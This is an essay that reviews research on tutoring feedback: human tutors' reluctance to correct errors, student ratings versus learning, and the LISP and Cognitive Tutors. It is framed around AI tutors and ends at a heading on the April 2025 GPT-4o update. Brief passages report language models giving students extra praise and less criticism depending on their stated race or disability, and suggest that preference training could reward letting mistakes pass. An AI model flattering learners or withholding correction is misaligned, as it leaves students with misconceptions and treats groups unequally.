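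A wrong guess of this kind is what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls a desirable difficulty, something that makes practice harder or slower but improves later memory. Other examples are spreading practice over several days and recalling a fact instead of rereading it. The benefit may not show at first. *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term problem-solving performance* (2025) compared students who studied worked examples with students who solved practice problems. The two groups did about equally well five minutes later, but the problem-solvers did better after a week. A tutor that judged the two methods by a quiz at the end of each session would see little difference between them.

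Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general knowledge questions, had them say how confident they were in each answer, and then showed them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been most confident about, an effect psychologists call hypercorrection. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention when an answer they were sure of turns out to be wrong. They may also know more about the subjects they feel confident about, which would make the right answer easier to remember.

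This is encouraging for anyone correcting mistakes with fractions, because children who make whole-number errors are often fairly confident in them. However, Hausman and Rhodes's results on conceptual questions suggest that a misconception is harder to correct than a factual error, such as naming the wrong capital city. Even with facts, Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that when people forgot a correction over the following week, they were more likely to return to an error they had once been sure of. One correction may not be enough, so a tutor should check again later.

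Finding out that they were wrong surprises people and helps them remember. If a tutor replies "Great thinking!" to a confident but wrong "2/5", the student loses that benefit. In the classroom designs, too, students hear the solution within a few lessons. None of this research supports leaving a student with the wrong answer.

### Learning more and feeling it less

The participants in Huelser and Metcalfe's experiment didn't realise that their errors had helped them, and students can misjudge a whole lesson similarly. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied this in introductory physics courses at Harvard by randomly splitting students into two groups. For one topic, the first group had a lecture from an experienced and highly rated instructor, who solved the sample problems for them. The second group tried the same problems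 together before the instructor went through the solutions. The groups swapped for the next topic, a crossover design that let the researchers compare the same students under both methods. The content and handouts were identical, and the instructors did not try to persuade students that either method was better.

After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test. They scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class than after the lecture, which would take an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning from the active class about half an SD lower.

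A good lecturer makes physics look easy, and students can mistake following an explanation easily for being able to solve the problem themselves. Struggling with a problem shows them the gaps in their understanding. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students in advance that the struggle is a sign of learning.

Both groups received the right solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that students dislike correction. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students told the researchers afterwards that the active classes felt disjointed and that they worried nobody would correct their errors. They seem to have disliked the effort and the interruptions and, if anything, wanted more correction. This fits poorly with the claim that learners prefer agreement, but it supports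 the broader worry that people reward whatever feels smooth.

It is unclear how general the result is. Boise State University's summary for teachers repeats the researchers' caveat that the students had little experience of classes like this. Students who are used to them may judge them better. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another crossover trial, medical students thought they had learned more in the active session than in the lecture, and they enjoyed it more. The medical students were older and had already completed at least one degree.

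Other studies fall in between. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little, though the two groups of students may have differed in other ways. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to analyse either data from an experiment they had taken part in or ready-made data. The students who had taken part knew more and felt more confident, but were no more satisfied. Only 39 students answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a small difference in satisfaction.

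### Course evaluations and later results

Universities have collected students' ratings of their teachers for decades, so researchers can compare the ratings with students' later achievement. The comparison is difficult because students usually choose their professors, and a popular professor may attract stronger students or students who want an easy mark.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids this problem by using records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Students in the same course take the same exams and must later take more advanced courses that build on it. Carrell and West could therefore measure separately how well each professor's students did in that professor's course and in the next one.

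Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in the current course, but the ratings poorly predicted how those students did later. In mathematics, students whose professors got the best results in the first course did worse in later courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* concludes in its published abstract that professors who are good at raising current results teach in ways that improve their evaluations but harm later achievement. One explanation is that these professors concentrate on exam material, which helps and pleases their students at the time. A tutor that walks a student through tonight's homework could appeal to students for the same reason.

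The physicist Orzel, in the blog post *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, describes as small the negative relationship between early and later results in data on more than 10,000 students. A military academy is also an unusual setting. But Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found something similar at Bocconi University in Milan, where the professors whose students did best in later courses tended to get worse evaluations, and where evaluations also varied with the weather.

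Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) looked at a larger body of research on courses in which several instructors teach separate groups of students who then take a common exam. An influential 1981 review had found a fairly strong correlation (0.43) between an instructor's ratings and the group's results. Uttl and colleagues showed that small studies with improbably large correlations had inflated this figure. In their own analysis, ratings explained at most about 1% of the differences in learning.

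Defenders of course evaluations can reasonably reply that instructors have little room to make a difference when their groups share a textbook, a syllabus and an exam, so the correlation would be weak even if students were good judges of teaching. Ratings, though they may be a poor measure of learning, can also show a university things that an exam can't, such as whether a professor turns up on time or treats students with contempt.

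Carrell and West found that ratings predicted results in the current course, which doesn't support the view, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019), that student evaluations seem to be "completely uncorrelated with actual learning". High ratings also don't have to come at the expense of learning. The medical students liked the active class, and in a 2026 experiment on AI tutoring, ratings and learning rose together. It is safer to conclude that a rating may or may not follow learning, and that a developer can't tell which without testing students later.

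Ratings of a tutor are probably worse evidence than course evaluations in one respect. By the end of a course, students have usually had some marked work back, so they have some idea of what they got wrong. A student who rates a tutor's reply a few seconds after reading it has only her own impression, and students' answers to "do you understand?" are a poor guide to whether they do. If the tutor has praised her method and not corrected her answer of 2/5, she thinks she got the sum right and has no reason to give the reply a low rating.

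## Human tutors who did not say "no"

Human tutors often avoid telling students that they are wrong, even though nobody trained them on ratings of their replies. In the early 1990s, psychologists at what is now the University of Memphis videotaped ordinary tutoring sessions and transcribed them in full, including the "ums" and pauses. Few researchers had studied tutoring this closely, and most of those who had chose unusually skilled tutors.

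*Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) describes two sets of recorded tutoring sessions. In one, three graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates in research methods, a psychology course on designing experiments and analysing the results. The whole class had to take part, so the students ranged from strong to weak. In the other, ten high-school students tutored 13 seventh-graders who were struggling with algebra, often with fractions or negative numbers. These 22 algebra sessions were almost all the algebra tutoring that one school's seventh-graders received in a month.

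None of the tutors had much training. The high-school students had tutored for nine hours on average before the recordings, and the graduate students had never tutored research methods. This makes them fairly typical, because most tutors in schools are older pupils, classroom assistants or volunteers.

### Five steps

Most of the conversations followed the same pattern, which Graesser and colleagues call a five-step dialogue frame.

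1. The tutor asks a question.
2. The student answers.
3. The tutor gives brief feedback, such as "right", "okay" or a nod.
4. The tutor and student improve the answer together.
5. The tutor checks whether the student understands.

Classroom teachers usually stop after the third step, and Graesser and colleagues suggest that the other two may be why tutoring works better than ordinary lessons.

In one session the tutor asked what a factorial design is, meaning an experiment that varies two or more things at once. The student replied that it has two variables. The tutor said "Uh-huh" and began a fuller definition, "two or more independent variables and one", then paused for the student to add "dependent variable". The tutor asked "Do you see that?" and the student said "Uh-huh". Together they had produced a good definition, but the tutor never said that the student's first answer had fallen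 short.

### How the tutors treated wrong answers

Experts graded the students' answers, and the researchers looked at how the tutors responded. Tutors openly acknowledged errors only 24% of the time. They supplied a correct answer 38% of the time, often without saying the student was wrong. They also gave hints (28%), long explanations or solutions (25%) and leading questions (19%), sometimes in combination. Students caught their own errors only 2% of the time.

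The table shows how often tutors gave positive or negative feedback on answers of different quality. The remaining answers got a neutral response or none.

| Student's answer | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Contained an error | 31% | 24% |
| Vague | 38% | 10% |
| Partly right | 62% | 7% |
| Completely right | 78% | 0% |

The feedback carried some information, since tutors responded positively to right answers much more often than to wrong ones. But after an error, a student was about as likely to hear something encouraging as something negative. Grading the answers took expertise in research methods, so these figures probably describe the graduate students rather than the teenagers teaching algebra.

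The tutors seem to have noticed the errors. After a wrong answer to a "how" or "why" question, they added correct information 81% of the time, compared with about 60% after other answers, but they didn't explain why they were adding it. In one session, a tutor pointed to a bar graph and asked what it was called. The student said "A histogram", which is a different kind of chart, and the tutor replied "Allright, or a bar graph." The student could easily have concluded that the two names mean the same thing.

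The recordings can't show how many of these replies were supportive non-correction, because that depends on what the student believed afterwards. Some students must have realised that a new answer meant theirs was wrong, and others heard it in the tutor's voice. When the researchers watched the videotapes, about a third of the feedback that had looked neutral on paper turned out to be positive or negative. A tutor that only types has no tone of voice, so its "okay" is more ambiguous.

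### Saving face

Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995), in *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, think the tutors were being polite. They base this on politeness theory, which Brown and Levinson developed by comparing English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal. In this theory everyone has a "face", a self-image that other people can damage. People want others to approve of them, and they want to make their own decisions. Telling a student that 2/5 is wrong can make her feel that the tutor disapproves, and telling her to do the sum again takes away a decision.

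The threat is greater when two people don't know each other and one has power over the other, as in most tutoring. Speakers deal with it by agreeing before they disagree, by hinting, or by talking about what people generally do. These habits keep a conversation pleasant but can leave a student unsure whether the answer was right.

In one of the algebra sessions, a tutor was teaching a student to multiply two brackets using the FOIL method ("first, outside, inside, last"). To multiply (x + 2) by (x + 3), for example, the student would multiply the first terms to get x², the outside terms to get 3x, the inside terms to get 2x and the last terms to get 6. These add up to x² + 5x + 6.

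The student said he had done it another way and mumbled through his solution. The tutor replied "Right", said this was one way to do it, and explained that most people prefer FOIL. According to Person and colleagues, the student's method does not work. The transcript doesn't include the method, but a common mistake is to multiply only the first terms and the last terms, which in the example gives x² + 6. When x is 1, the brackets equal 3 and 4, so the product should be 12, but x² + 6 equals 7.

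The tutor taught a correct method but presented it as the one most people like, which made the student's mistake look like a matter of taste. A student who finds his own method easier has no reason to give it up, and he now has a tutor's word that it works. He may be worse off than if the tutor had ignored his method.

Politeness may not fully explain this. The tutor was a high-school student listening to someone mumble, and may not have followed the method well enough to see the problem. Person and colleagues also chose their examples to illustrate the theory and did not count how often tutors used each kind of politeness. They had the impression that the research methods tutors relied on politeness more than the algebra tutors did, perhaps because a number is more obviously right or wrong than an opinion about an experiment.

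In another algebra session, a student suggested subtracting two fractions the same way as in an earlier problem. The tutor replied, "Well, um, actually, no, no, you couldn't do that. Sorry." The tutor hesitated and apologised but still told the student that the method was wrong.

The Memphis tutors let mistakes pass even though no preference training had taught them to. Such training could strengthen the habit in language models if the people who rate replies are as polite as those tutors. Some tests of AI tutors deliberately add pressure on the tutor to spare the student embarrassment.

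### "Do you understand?"

In the last of the five steps, the Memphis tutors nearly always (92% of the time) just asked whether the student understood. They occasionally asked a simple follow-up question but rarely set another problem.

*Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) compared the replies of students in a research methods course with their results in the course. How often a student answered "yes" had almost no relation to their exam score (a correlation of 0.07) or final grade (0.05). Students who more often said they did not understand tended to do better in the exam (0.42), probably because students need to know something about a subject to notice what they are missing.

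The second result is less certain than the first. It comes from fewer than 30 students, and only 7% of their replies were "no". The link with final grades was weaker (0.20) and could be due to chance. But an earlier study of physics students by Chi and colleagues also found that the better students more often said they didn't understand.

Some students may have said "yes" out of politeness, since "I don't understand" can sound like a complaint about the explanation. Others probably believed they understood. One algebra tutor repeatedly asked a student whether word problems were giving any trouble, and the student said they weren't. The tutor then set one in which Dan had earned $56, twice as much as Jim, and asked for an equation. An equation such as 56 = 2j would have been correct, but the student said, "I can't write the equations."

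Students' answers to real questions were a much better guide. The more often a student's answers were wrong, vague or missing, the lower the exam score tended to be (correlation −0.52). A tutor that has just explained why 1/2 + 1/3 is not 2/5 will therefore learn more by asking the student to solve 1/4 + 1/5 than by asking whether the explanation made sense.

### The case for indirect correction

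Tutoring can evidently work well even when tutors seldom say "no". In the studies that Graesser and colleagues cite, tutors like these had an advantage of 0.4 to 2.3 SD over classroom teaching, and their amount of training made no clear difference. But the Memphis students also got correct answers, hints and explanations, and the researchers had no comparison group whose tutors corrected them openly. Such a group might have learned even more.

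Skilled tutors also correct students indirectly. Fox found that they often paused, hesitated or changed their tone instead of saying that an answer was wrong. The Memphis tutors didn't do this. They paused after 8% of wrong answers and 13% of completely right ones, so their students couldn't tell from a pause that an answer was wrong.

Lepper and his colleagues studied highly effective tutors of children who were behind in mathematics. These tutors were gentle about mistakes and worked hard to protect the children's confidence. For example, they might describe an easy problem as difficult, so that a child who solved it would feel capable and a child who failed could blame the problem. Graesser and colleagues give another reason for a gentle approach: students whose tutor points out every mistake may not learn to find mistakes themselves.

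These tutors' success doesn't prove that indirect correction was the cause. Most such studies followed only a few tutors, who differed from the Memphis tutors in knowledge and experience as well as in manner. Their students could often tell that something was wrong. If a student recognises a pause as "no", the pause is corrective feedback, even if the transcript contains no spoken correction.

With software, researchers can change how politely a tutor speaks while keeping the lesson the same. In *Experimental Evaluation of Polite Interaction Tactics for Pedagogical Agents*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues had people learn to run a simulated factory with help from an animated tutor, while a person in another room chose its advice. The direct version gave orders, and the polite version made suggestions such as "Do you want to save the factory now?" Afterwards, both groups scored the same on easy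 questions, but on difficult ones the polite group averaged 10.5 out of 17 and the direct group 8.8. Only 11 people took part in the main phase, all men who worked in or studied engineering.

In a larger follow-up, *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, Wang and Johnson analysed results from 50 adults who spent two hours learning Iraqi Arabic from a program. When a learner misunderstood a phrase, the direct version began with "No", gave the phrase's real meaning and told the learner to try again. The polite version first said that people usually found the question hard, then gave the same meaning and suggested that "we try it again".

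| Average result | Polite version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quiz | 7.08 | 6.56 |
| Spoken answers | 5.08 | 3.64 |
| Multiple-choice answers | 1.92 | 2.68 |
| Rise in confidence about learning Arabic | 0.85 | 0.37 |

Only the differences in spoken answers and confidence were statistically significant, both narrowly. Wang and Johnson point out that speaking was the hardest part of the quiz and the closest to real conversation. But they also compared three kinds of question, which makes a chance result more likely. The quiz came straight after the training, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasted. When McLaren and colleagues earlier tested polite software in classrooms, they found no benefit to learning.

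These experiments show at most that politeness sometimes helps. They offer little support for leaving errors alone, because the polite Arabic tutor still gave learners the right meaning and asked them to try again. On this evidence, a developer can make an AI tutor polite without making students learn less, as long as it still corrects them.

The best level of politeness may also change during a session. Downes, who writes about online learning, quotes a study in which the tutors in the most effective sessions started politely and gradually became more direct. This could just mean tutors relax when a student is doing well. *Investigating the Role of Politeness in Human-Human Online Tutoring* (Lin, Lang and colleagues, 2020) examined a large collection of online sessions and found that tutors were about equally polite at the start of every conversation, while students who had solved the problem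 were more polite at the end.

### Asking tutors to be more direct

Person and colleagues suggest that tutors and students agree on ground rules before they begin. The tutor would explain that normal manners don't fully apply, and that hearing "No, your answer is wrong" is part of the process. Students who expected this might find it less embarrassing.

Two experiments suggest that tutors stay polite even when encouraged to be direct. In *Managing Face Threats and Instructions in Online Tutoring*, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2013) advised some tutors to avoid restricting learners' autonomy when explaining or correcting, and encouraged others to communicate clearly and explicitly. The second group made more requests and gave more hints but, unexpectedly, also used more polite phrases to soften what they said. This combination of directness and politeness is arguably what a student needs. Brummernhenrich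 and Jucks caution that it is still unclear whether tutors avoid direct instruction because they see it as a threat to the learner's face.

In the other experiment, Brummernhenrich, Jucks and Päuler-Kuppinger (2016) asked people to judge experts giving instruction online. People liked polite experts best, and announcing the need to be direct did not make blunt messages more welcome. This is discouraging for the idea of ground rules, but the experiment measured opinions of the experts, not learning. Developers who rely on users' ratings would face a similar problem, since users may mark down a blunt reply even after a warning.

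### Gentler criticism for some students

Tutors and teachers aren't equally polite to everyone. In 1998 the social psychologist Kent Harber reported an experiment in which white American undergraduates commented on badly written essays. They were more lenient about the content when they believed the writer was Black. Harber's explanation is that they worried about seeming prejudiced, including to themselves.

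In 2012, Harber and colleagues found a similar pattern among teachers. They asked 113 white schoolteachers to comment on a poor essay, supposedly by a white, Black or Latino student. The teachers gave more positive feedback when they thought the student was Latino. They did the same when they thought the student was Black, but only if they felt little support from their colleagues.

Students who get gentler comments learn less about what is wrong with their work, even when the teacher means to be kind. Wise feedback avoids this problem because it keeps the criticism.

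Language models can show a similar bias. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Tan, Phalen and Demszky had four models comment on the same eighth-grade essays while varying what the prompt said about the student. When the prompt mentioned a student's race, language background or disability, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantial criticism. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently. But schools that want personalised feedback may give an AI tutor this kind of information about every student.

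## The LISP Tutor and the Cognitive Tutor: correction built into the program

In 1983, John Anderson and other psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University began building tutoring programs, including one for LISP, a programming language, and another for geometry proofs. The programs compared each step with a set of stored rules and responded to a wrong step in the same way whichever student had typed it. The psychologists mainly wanted to test Anderson's theory of how people learn skills, and the students did better than the researchers expected. Their later programs include the Cognitive Tutor, which teaches mathematics in American schools.

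Students who use these programs nearly always find out when a step is wrong. The group also built versions that corrected students later or hardly at all, to measure what students lose when a tutor lets mistakes pass.

### Recognising a mistake

In Anderson's theory, a skill consists of many small rules, each linking a goal to an action. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) give an example from geometry in *Cognitive Tutors*: if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, set the smaller goal of proving their corresponding parts congruent. A teacher can tell students a theorem, but according to the theory, they learn when to use it only by solving problems.

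The designers write these rules into the program, along with faulty or "buggy" rules for the mistakes they expect students to make. For 1/2 + 1/3, a program might contain these three rules.

| Rule | If the goal is to | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | add fractions with different denominators | rewrite them with a common denominator | 3/6 + 2/6 |
| Correct | add fractions with the same denominator | add the numerators and keep the denominator | 5/6 |
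| Faulty | add any two fractions | add the numerators and add the denominators | 2/5 |

Matching a student's actions to such rules is called model tracing. In the original LISP Tutor it worked like this.

1. The program uses its correct rules to work out every acceptable next step.
2. The student types something.
3. If it matches an acceptable step, the program lets the student continue without comment.
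4. If it matches a faulty rule, the program explains that particular error and asks for another try.
5. If it matches nothing, the program still treats it as an error. After two unrecognised errors, or three of the same kind, it supplies the next step and explains it.

The LISP Tutor checked almost every symbol a student typed. In one exercise, students wrote a program that listed the whole numbers up to a given number. A student who had a list containing 8 and wanted to put 7 in front of it might choose a command that produced a list inside a list, (7 (8)). The tutor would point this out, show that the goal was (7 8), and suggest trying another command. For a different, half-right step in the same exercise, it responded "You've got the right idea" and then explained what was missing. The designers wrote the encouragement and the correction as a single message, so the student received both.

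Model tracing can make the opposite mistake and reject a good answer that nobody anticipated. Some later versions of the LISP Tutor ran any finished program they did not recognise to see whether it worked, and about 5% of those programs did. The share is small, but students who find unusual solutions may be among the best in the class.

### Estimating what a student knows

Model tracing evaluates a single step. The LISP Tutor also estimated the probability that the student had learned each rule, to decide what to teach next. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) describes the method, now usually called Bayesian knowledge tracing because it uses Bayes' rule to update a probability with new evidence. The method requires four numbers for each rule.

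- L is the probability that the student already knows the rule, say 0.4.
- S, for slip, is the probability that a student who knows it gets the answer wrong anyway, say 0.1.
- G, for guess, is the probability that a student who doesn't know it gets the answer right anyway, say 0.2.
- T is the probability that a student who doesn't know it learns it from this exercise, say 0.1.

The program first works out how likely it is that the student knew the rule, given the answer:

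After a right answer: K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the rule:

New L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose the student gets a fraction sum right. The probability that she knew the rule and used it properly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that she didn't know it and guessed is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. So K is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.78. If she gets it wrong, K is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the new estimate is about 0.17.

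Suppose she writes 2/5 and the tutor accepts it. The estimate rises to 0.78 when it should have fallen to 0.17. If the tutor accepts two more such answers, the estimate reaches 0.99, whereas three answers marked wrong would have left it at about 0.12. Designers often treat a rule as learned once the estimate passes 0.95, so the program would stop setting problems on a rule she doesn't know.

Anderson and colleagues could use estimates from correctly marked answers to predict fairly accurately how likely students were to solve each problem on a later test. The LISP Tutor kept giving students practice on a section until the estimates were high enough. This approach, called mastery learning, raised achievement substantially.

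Mastery learning also accounts for much of the 2 SD gain famously claimed for human tutors. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) point out in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that, in the two studies behind this claim, classes that used mastery learning without tutors scored 1.2 SD above ordinary classes. Making sure students have learned one thing before they start the next may help them as much as individual attention.

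### Four ways to respond to an error

The early version of Anderson's theory predicted that students learn best when a tutor corrects each error immediately. Albert Corbett and Anderson tested this with four versions of the LISP Tutor. Students worked through the same exercises in five lessons of increasing difficulty, then took one test on paper and another in ordinary programming software. Anderson and colleagues report these average scores.

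| Version | What happened after an error | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The tutor explained the error and required a correction | 55% |
| Error flagging | The tutor put the error in bold, and the student could fix it, ask about it or carry on | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | The tutor did nothing until the student asked for a check | 58% |
| No feedback | The student could ask only whether the whole solution was right | 43% |

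The first three groups did not differ significantly in performance, and all did better than the fourth. The groups differed more in speed. Students with immediate feedback finished first, followed by those with error flagging and those with feedback on demand. Students with no feedback took about three times as long as the fastest group and still failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Corbett and Anderson (2001) report the same pattern in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*.

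Anderson and colleagues conclude that test results depend mainly on how many problems students end up solving and understanding. The timing of a correction affects how long that takes. This supports tutors that delay a correction or wait for a request, as long as the student eventually resolves the error.

The fourth group was better off than a student whose tutor praises a wrong answer, because these students could check their solutions and a faulty program usually produces the wrong output. A child who writes 2/5 sees no such sign of a mistake. The gap between 43% and the other scores may therefore understate the harm of encouraging students without correcting them.

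An earlier run of the experiment found no significant differences between the groups in speed or test results. Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, gave the four versions to 55 students for the first two lessons of a course. These exercises were easier, most students could eventually solve them without help, and the tutor showed the solution to anyone who gave up after at least five attempts. So even the students without feedback usually saw a right answer.

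### What students thought of being corrected

In the 1990 experiment, students filled in a questionnaire before the test. They thought the exercises were easier the less the tutor had pointed out their errors. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 7 (challenging), the average rating was 4.1 with immediate feedback and 2.8 with none. Students without feedback were also the most confident that they had learned the material (5.8 out of 7), although their test results were no better.

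The students' confidence was a poor guide to their results. The correlation between how well they thought they had learned the material and how well they did was 0.52 with immediate feedback and 0.24 without it. Each group had only about 14 students, so these correlations are imprecise. A difference is plausible, though, because students who rarely hear that they are wrong have less to base a judgement on, and could easily feel that they are learning well from a tutor that praises everything.

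Feeling more confident did not make students like the tutor more. The groups gave their tutors similar ratings in both experiments, and in the longer one students appreciated immediate help more as the exercises became harder. Students made many rude comments about a version that marked errors without explaining them. Anderson and colleagues mention that fights broke out over access to the geometry tutor, though computers were a novelty in schools in the 1980s.

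This is evidence against the idea that learners simply prefer agreement to correction. Some of them disliked being interrupted. In another study that Corbett and Anderson describe, students liked error flagging better than the version that stopped them and insisted on a correction. Most adults taking a programming course also want their programs to work, whereas a child doing fractions homework may just want to finish.

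In the 1990 experiment, only 3 of the 11 students with feedback on demand ever asked the tutor to check their work. Students whose errors the tutor flagged fixed 58% of them immediately, although they didn't have to. An AI tutor that mentions mistakes only when a student asks "Is this right?" will miss many of them, particularly because a student with a misconception has no reason to ask.

### Whether explanations help

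Students who got the LISP Tutor's explanations corrected 65% of their errors on the first attempt, compared with 38% for students who were told only that something was wrong. But the two groups scored 76% and 80% on the final exam, a gap that could be due to chance.

Jean McKendree was similarly disappointed with the geometry tutor. She then rewrote its messages to address the misunderstandings behind students' errors, and students who received the new messages learned more. Some students who didn't receive them finished the problems but still had their misunderstandings. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the LISP students had enough practice to make up for missing explanations, while the geometry students had only a fixed number of problems. A good explanation probably matters most when a student won't get much more practice.

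In a study of an algebra tutor, students did slightly, but not significantly, better with terse messages than with longer ones closer to natural English. Anderson and colleagues came to think that students see a tutoring program as a tool and have no interest in its prose. They advised against designing programs to imitate human tutors, which is how today's chatbots are designed.

### How much help to give

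Help makes a problem easier, but it can remove the thinking that the problem was supposed to require. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on the Cognitive Tutor, call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. In a passage that LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* reproduces, they call for experiments to find the best amount of help for a given goal and level of knowledge, and argue that researchers won't settle the dilemma "by determining which side is right".

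*When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning* (2026) applies the same dilemma to language models. After telling the student her 2/5 is wrong, a tutor still has to decide whether to show her the common denominator or let her look for it. The LISP experiments suggest that telling her about the error early saves time with little loss of learning.

Cognitive Tutors try to solve the dilemma by giving hints in stages, as Andes does. Many students click straight through to the last hint, which contains the answer; researchers call this help abuse. Others enter one number after another until the program accepts something. Both are examples of gaming the system, or using the software's feedback and hints to get through problems without learning the material.

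Ryan Baker and colleagues observed classes using a Cognitive Tutor in 2004 and found that students who often gamed the system did substantially worse on a later test than those who never did, even after accounting for prior knowledge. Gaming was more strongly linked to poor learning than any other way of avoiding work, such as chatting with friends. But gaming may be partly a symptom of struggling, because students who are lost may game more.

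Designers can reduce the effect of gaming on the program's estimates by counting a hint request as a wrong answer. But a student who games the program may be told about every error and eventually enter 5/6, yet still think that 1/4 + 1/5 is 2/9. Automatic correction tells her that an answer is wrong, which is necessary, but she also has to think about why.

### How much students learn

In 1984, students who used the LISP Tutor in a short course finished their exercises in 30% less time than students using ordinary programming software, and scored 43% higher on the test. In geometry, students who had a computer to themselves gained more than one standard deviation, while those who shared one gained little. An early algebra tutor had no effect, probably because its on-screen boxes looked nothing like algebra on paper.

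Broader reviews find smaller but still substantial benefits. VanLehn reviewed experiments on tutoring in 2011. Compared with no tutoring, programs that respond only to the final answer had an average effect of 0.31 SD, while those that respond to each step averaged 0.76 SD (VanLehn, 2012). This difference would fit with students learning more when they know where they made a mistake, although the two figures come from different studies. Programs that discuss the reasoning within each step averaged only 0.40 SD, so more detailed interaction did not reliably produce more learning.

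Kulik and Fletcher compared intelligent tutoring systems with conventional teaching in 50 evaluations. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to take an average student to the 75th percentile. The average gain was 0.73 SD on tests written by the researchers or teachers involved, but 0.13 SD on standardised tests.

Kulik and Fletcher think the standardised tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, miss the problem-solving skills that the programs teach. A sceptic would say that people who know a program tend to write tests that suit it. Both explanations are probably right. The tutors seem good at teaching the kinds of problem they contain, but much less effective at raising general mathematical ability. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, looked only at school mathematics and found at most a small positive effect.

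### The algebra trial

The largest test of the Cognitive Tutor was a trial of its first-year algebra course by John Pane and colleagues, published in 2014. They randomly assigned more than 100 American middle and high schools to use the course or keep their usual one. The course combined the software with a textbook and ordinary lessons. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second year.

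According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, the course made no significant difference in the first year. In the second, high-school students who used it did about 0.2 standard deviations better than the comparison group. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse gave the high-school results its top rating for research quality in its *WWC review of this study* (2016).

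Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to use the course. Anderson and colleagues had suggested as much in 1995, after finding that an earlier geometry tutor helped only the students of a teacher who had worked closely on the project. According to Kulik and Fletcher, that teacher walked around giving extra help while students used the software, whereas two less experienced teachers treated it as a replacement for themselves and marked papers.

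Sales and Pane (2018) examined the software's records and found that students often moved on without having shown mastery and worked through units out of order. Both were considerably more common in the second year, when the course had its larger effect. Perhaps experienced teachers knew when to overrule the software. It corrected mistakes in both years, but students benefited only in the second, so correction built into a program does not guarantee that a class will learn more.

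### AutoTutor and feedback in conversation

AutoTutor came from the Memphis group that had recorded human tutors avoiding "no". It asks students a question, such as why an object in a physics problem moves as it does, and discusses their typed answers with them. For each question, the designers list some common misconceptions and the points a good answer should contain. The program measures how close the student's words are in meaning to each of these.

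AutoTutor then uses a similarity score to choose a short response. It gives positive feedback, such as "Right", if the answer is close to one of the expected points, neutral feedback, such as "Okay", if the answer is vague, and negative feedback if it resembles a misconception. A hint, a question or a correction follows. Embarrassment may have influenced the human tutors' feedback, but it cannot affect a choice based on a similarity score.

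However, AutoTutor could score an answer wrongly. Its scoring method ignores word order, so it treats "the earth orbits the sun" and "the sun orbits the earth" as identical. The program could therefore praise a misconception by mistake, which harms students as much as praising it for any other reason.

Kulik and Fletcher list AutoTutor's gains over conventional teaching as 0.17 SD for a lesson on computers and 0.78 SD for a physics course, though the physics result came from only 29 students. They also examined six reports in which the comparison group read a text with much the same content as the tutoring, or watched recordings of other students being tutored. AutoTutor and similar programs outperformed these groups by an average of only 0.18 SD. Much of the benefit apparently comes from seeing the right explanation, which a student can also get from a well-written page. The six reports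 didn't include programs like the Cognitive Tutor, so its step-by-step marking may add more.

### What guaranteed correction costs

Before a student can use a Cognitive Tutor, designers have to create its interface, select the problems, write the correct and faulty rules, and add messages for each error, all by hand. Older systems took an estimated 200 to 300 hours of work for each hour of teaching.

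Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, offer a cheaper method. A lesson author solves sample problems on the screen, including some likely mistakes, and the program compares students' steps with these examples. The method requires no programming, and they estimate that it cuts the cost by a factor of four to eight, though the lesson author still has to anticipate what students will do.

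The method also suits some subjects much better than others. A fraction sum has a few possible next steps, and a short LISP program has a manageable number. A designer couldn't list all the possible next steps in an essay on the causes of the First World War, or foresee every way a student could misunderstand the subject. Even in mathematics, the geometry tutor taught formal proofs when many educators wanted schools to spend more time on general reasoning.

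Language models remove most of this work. A teacher can ask one to discuss fractions or the First World War without writing any rules, though models can still overlook wrong steps.

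## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how rewarding approval produces agreement

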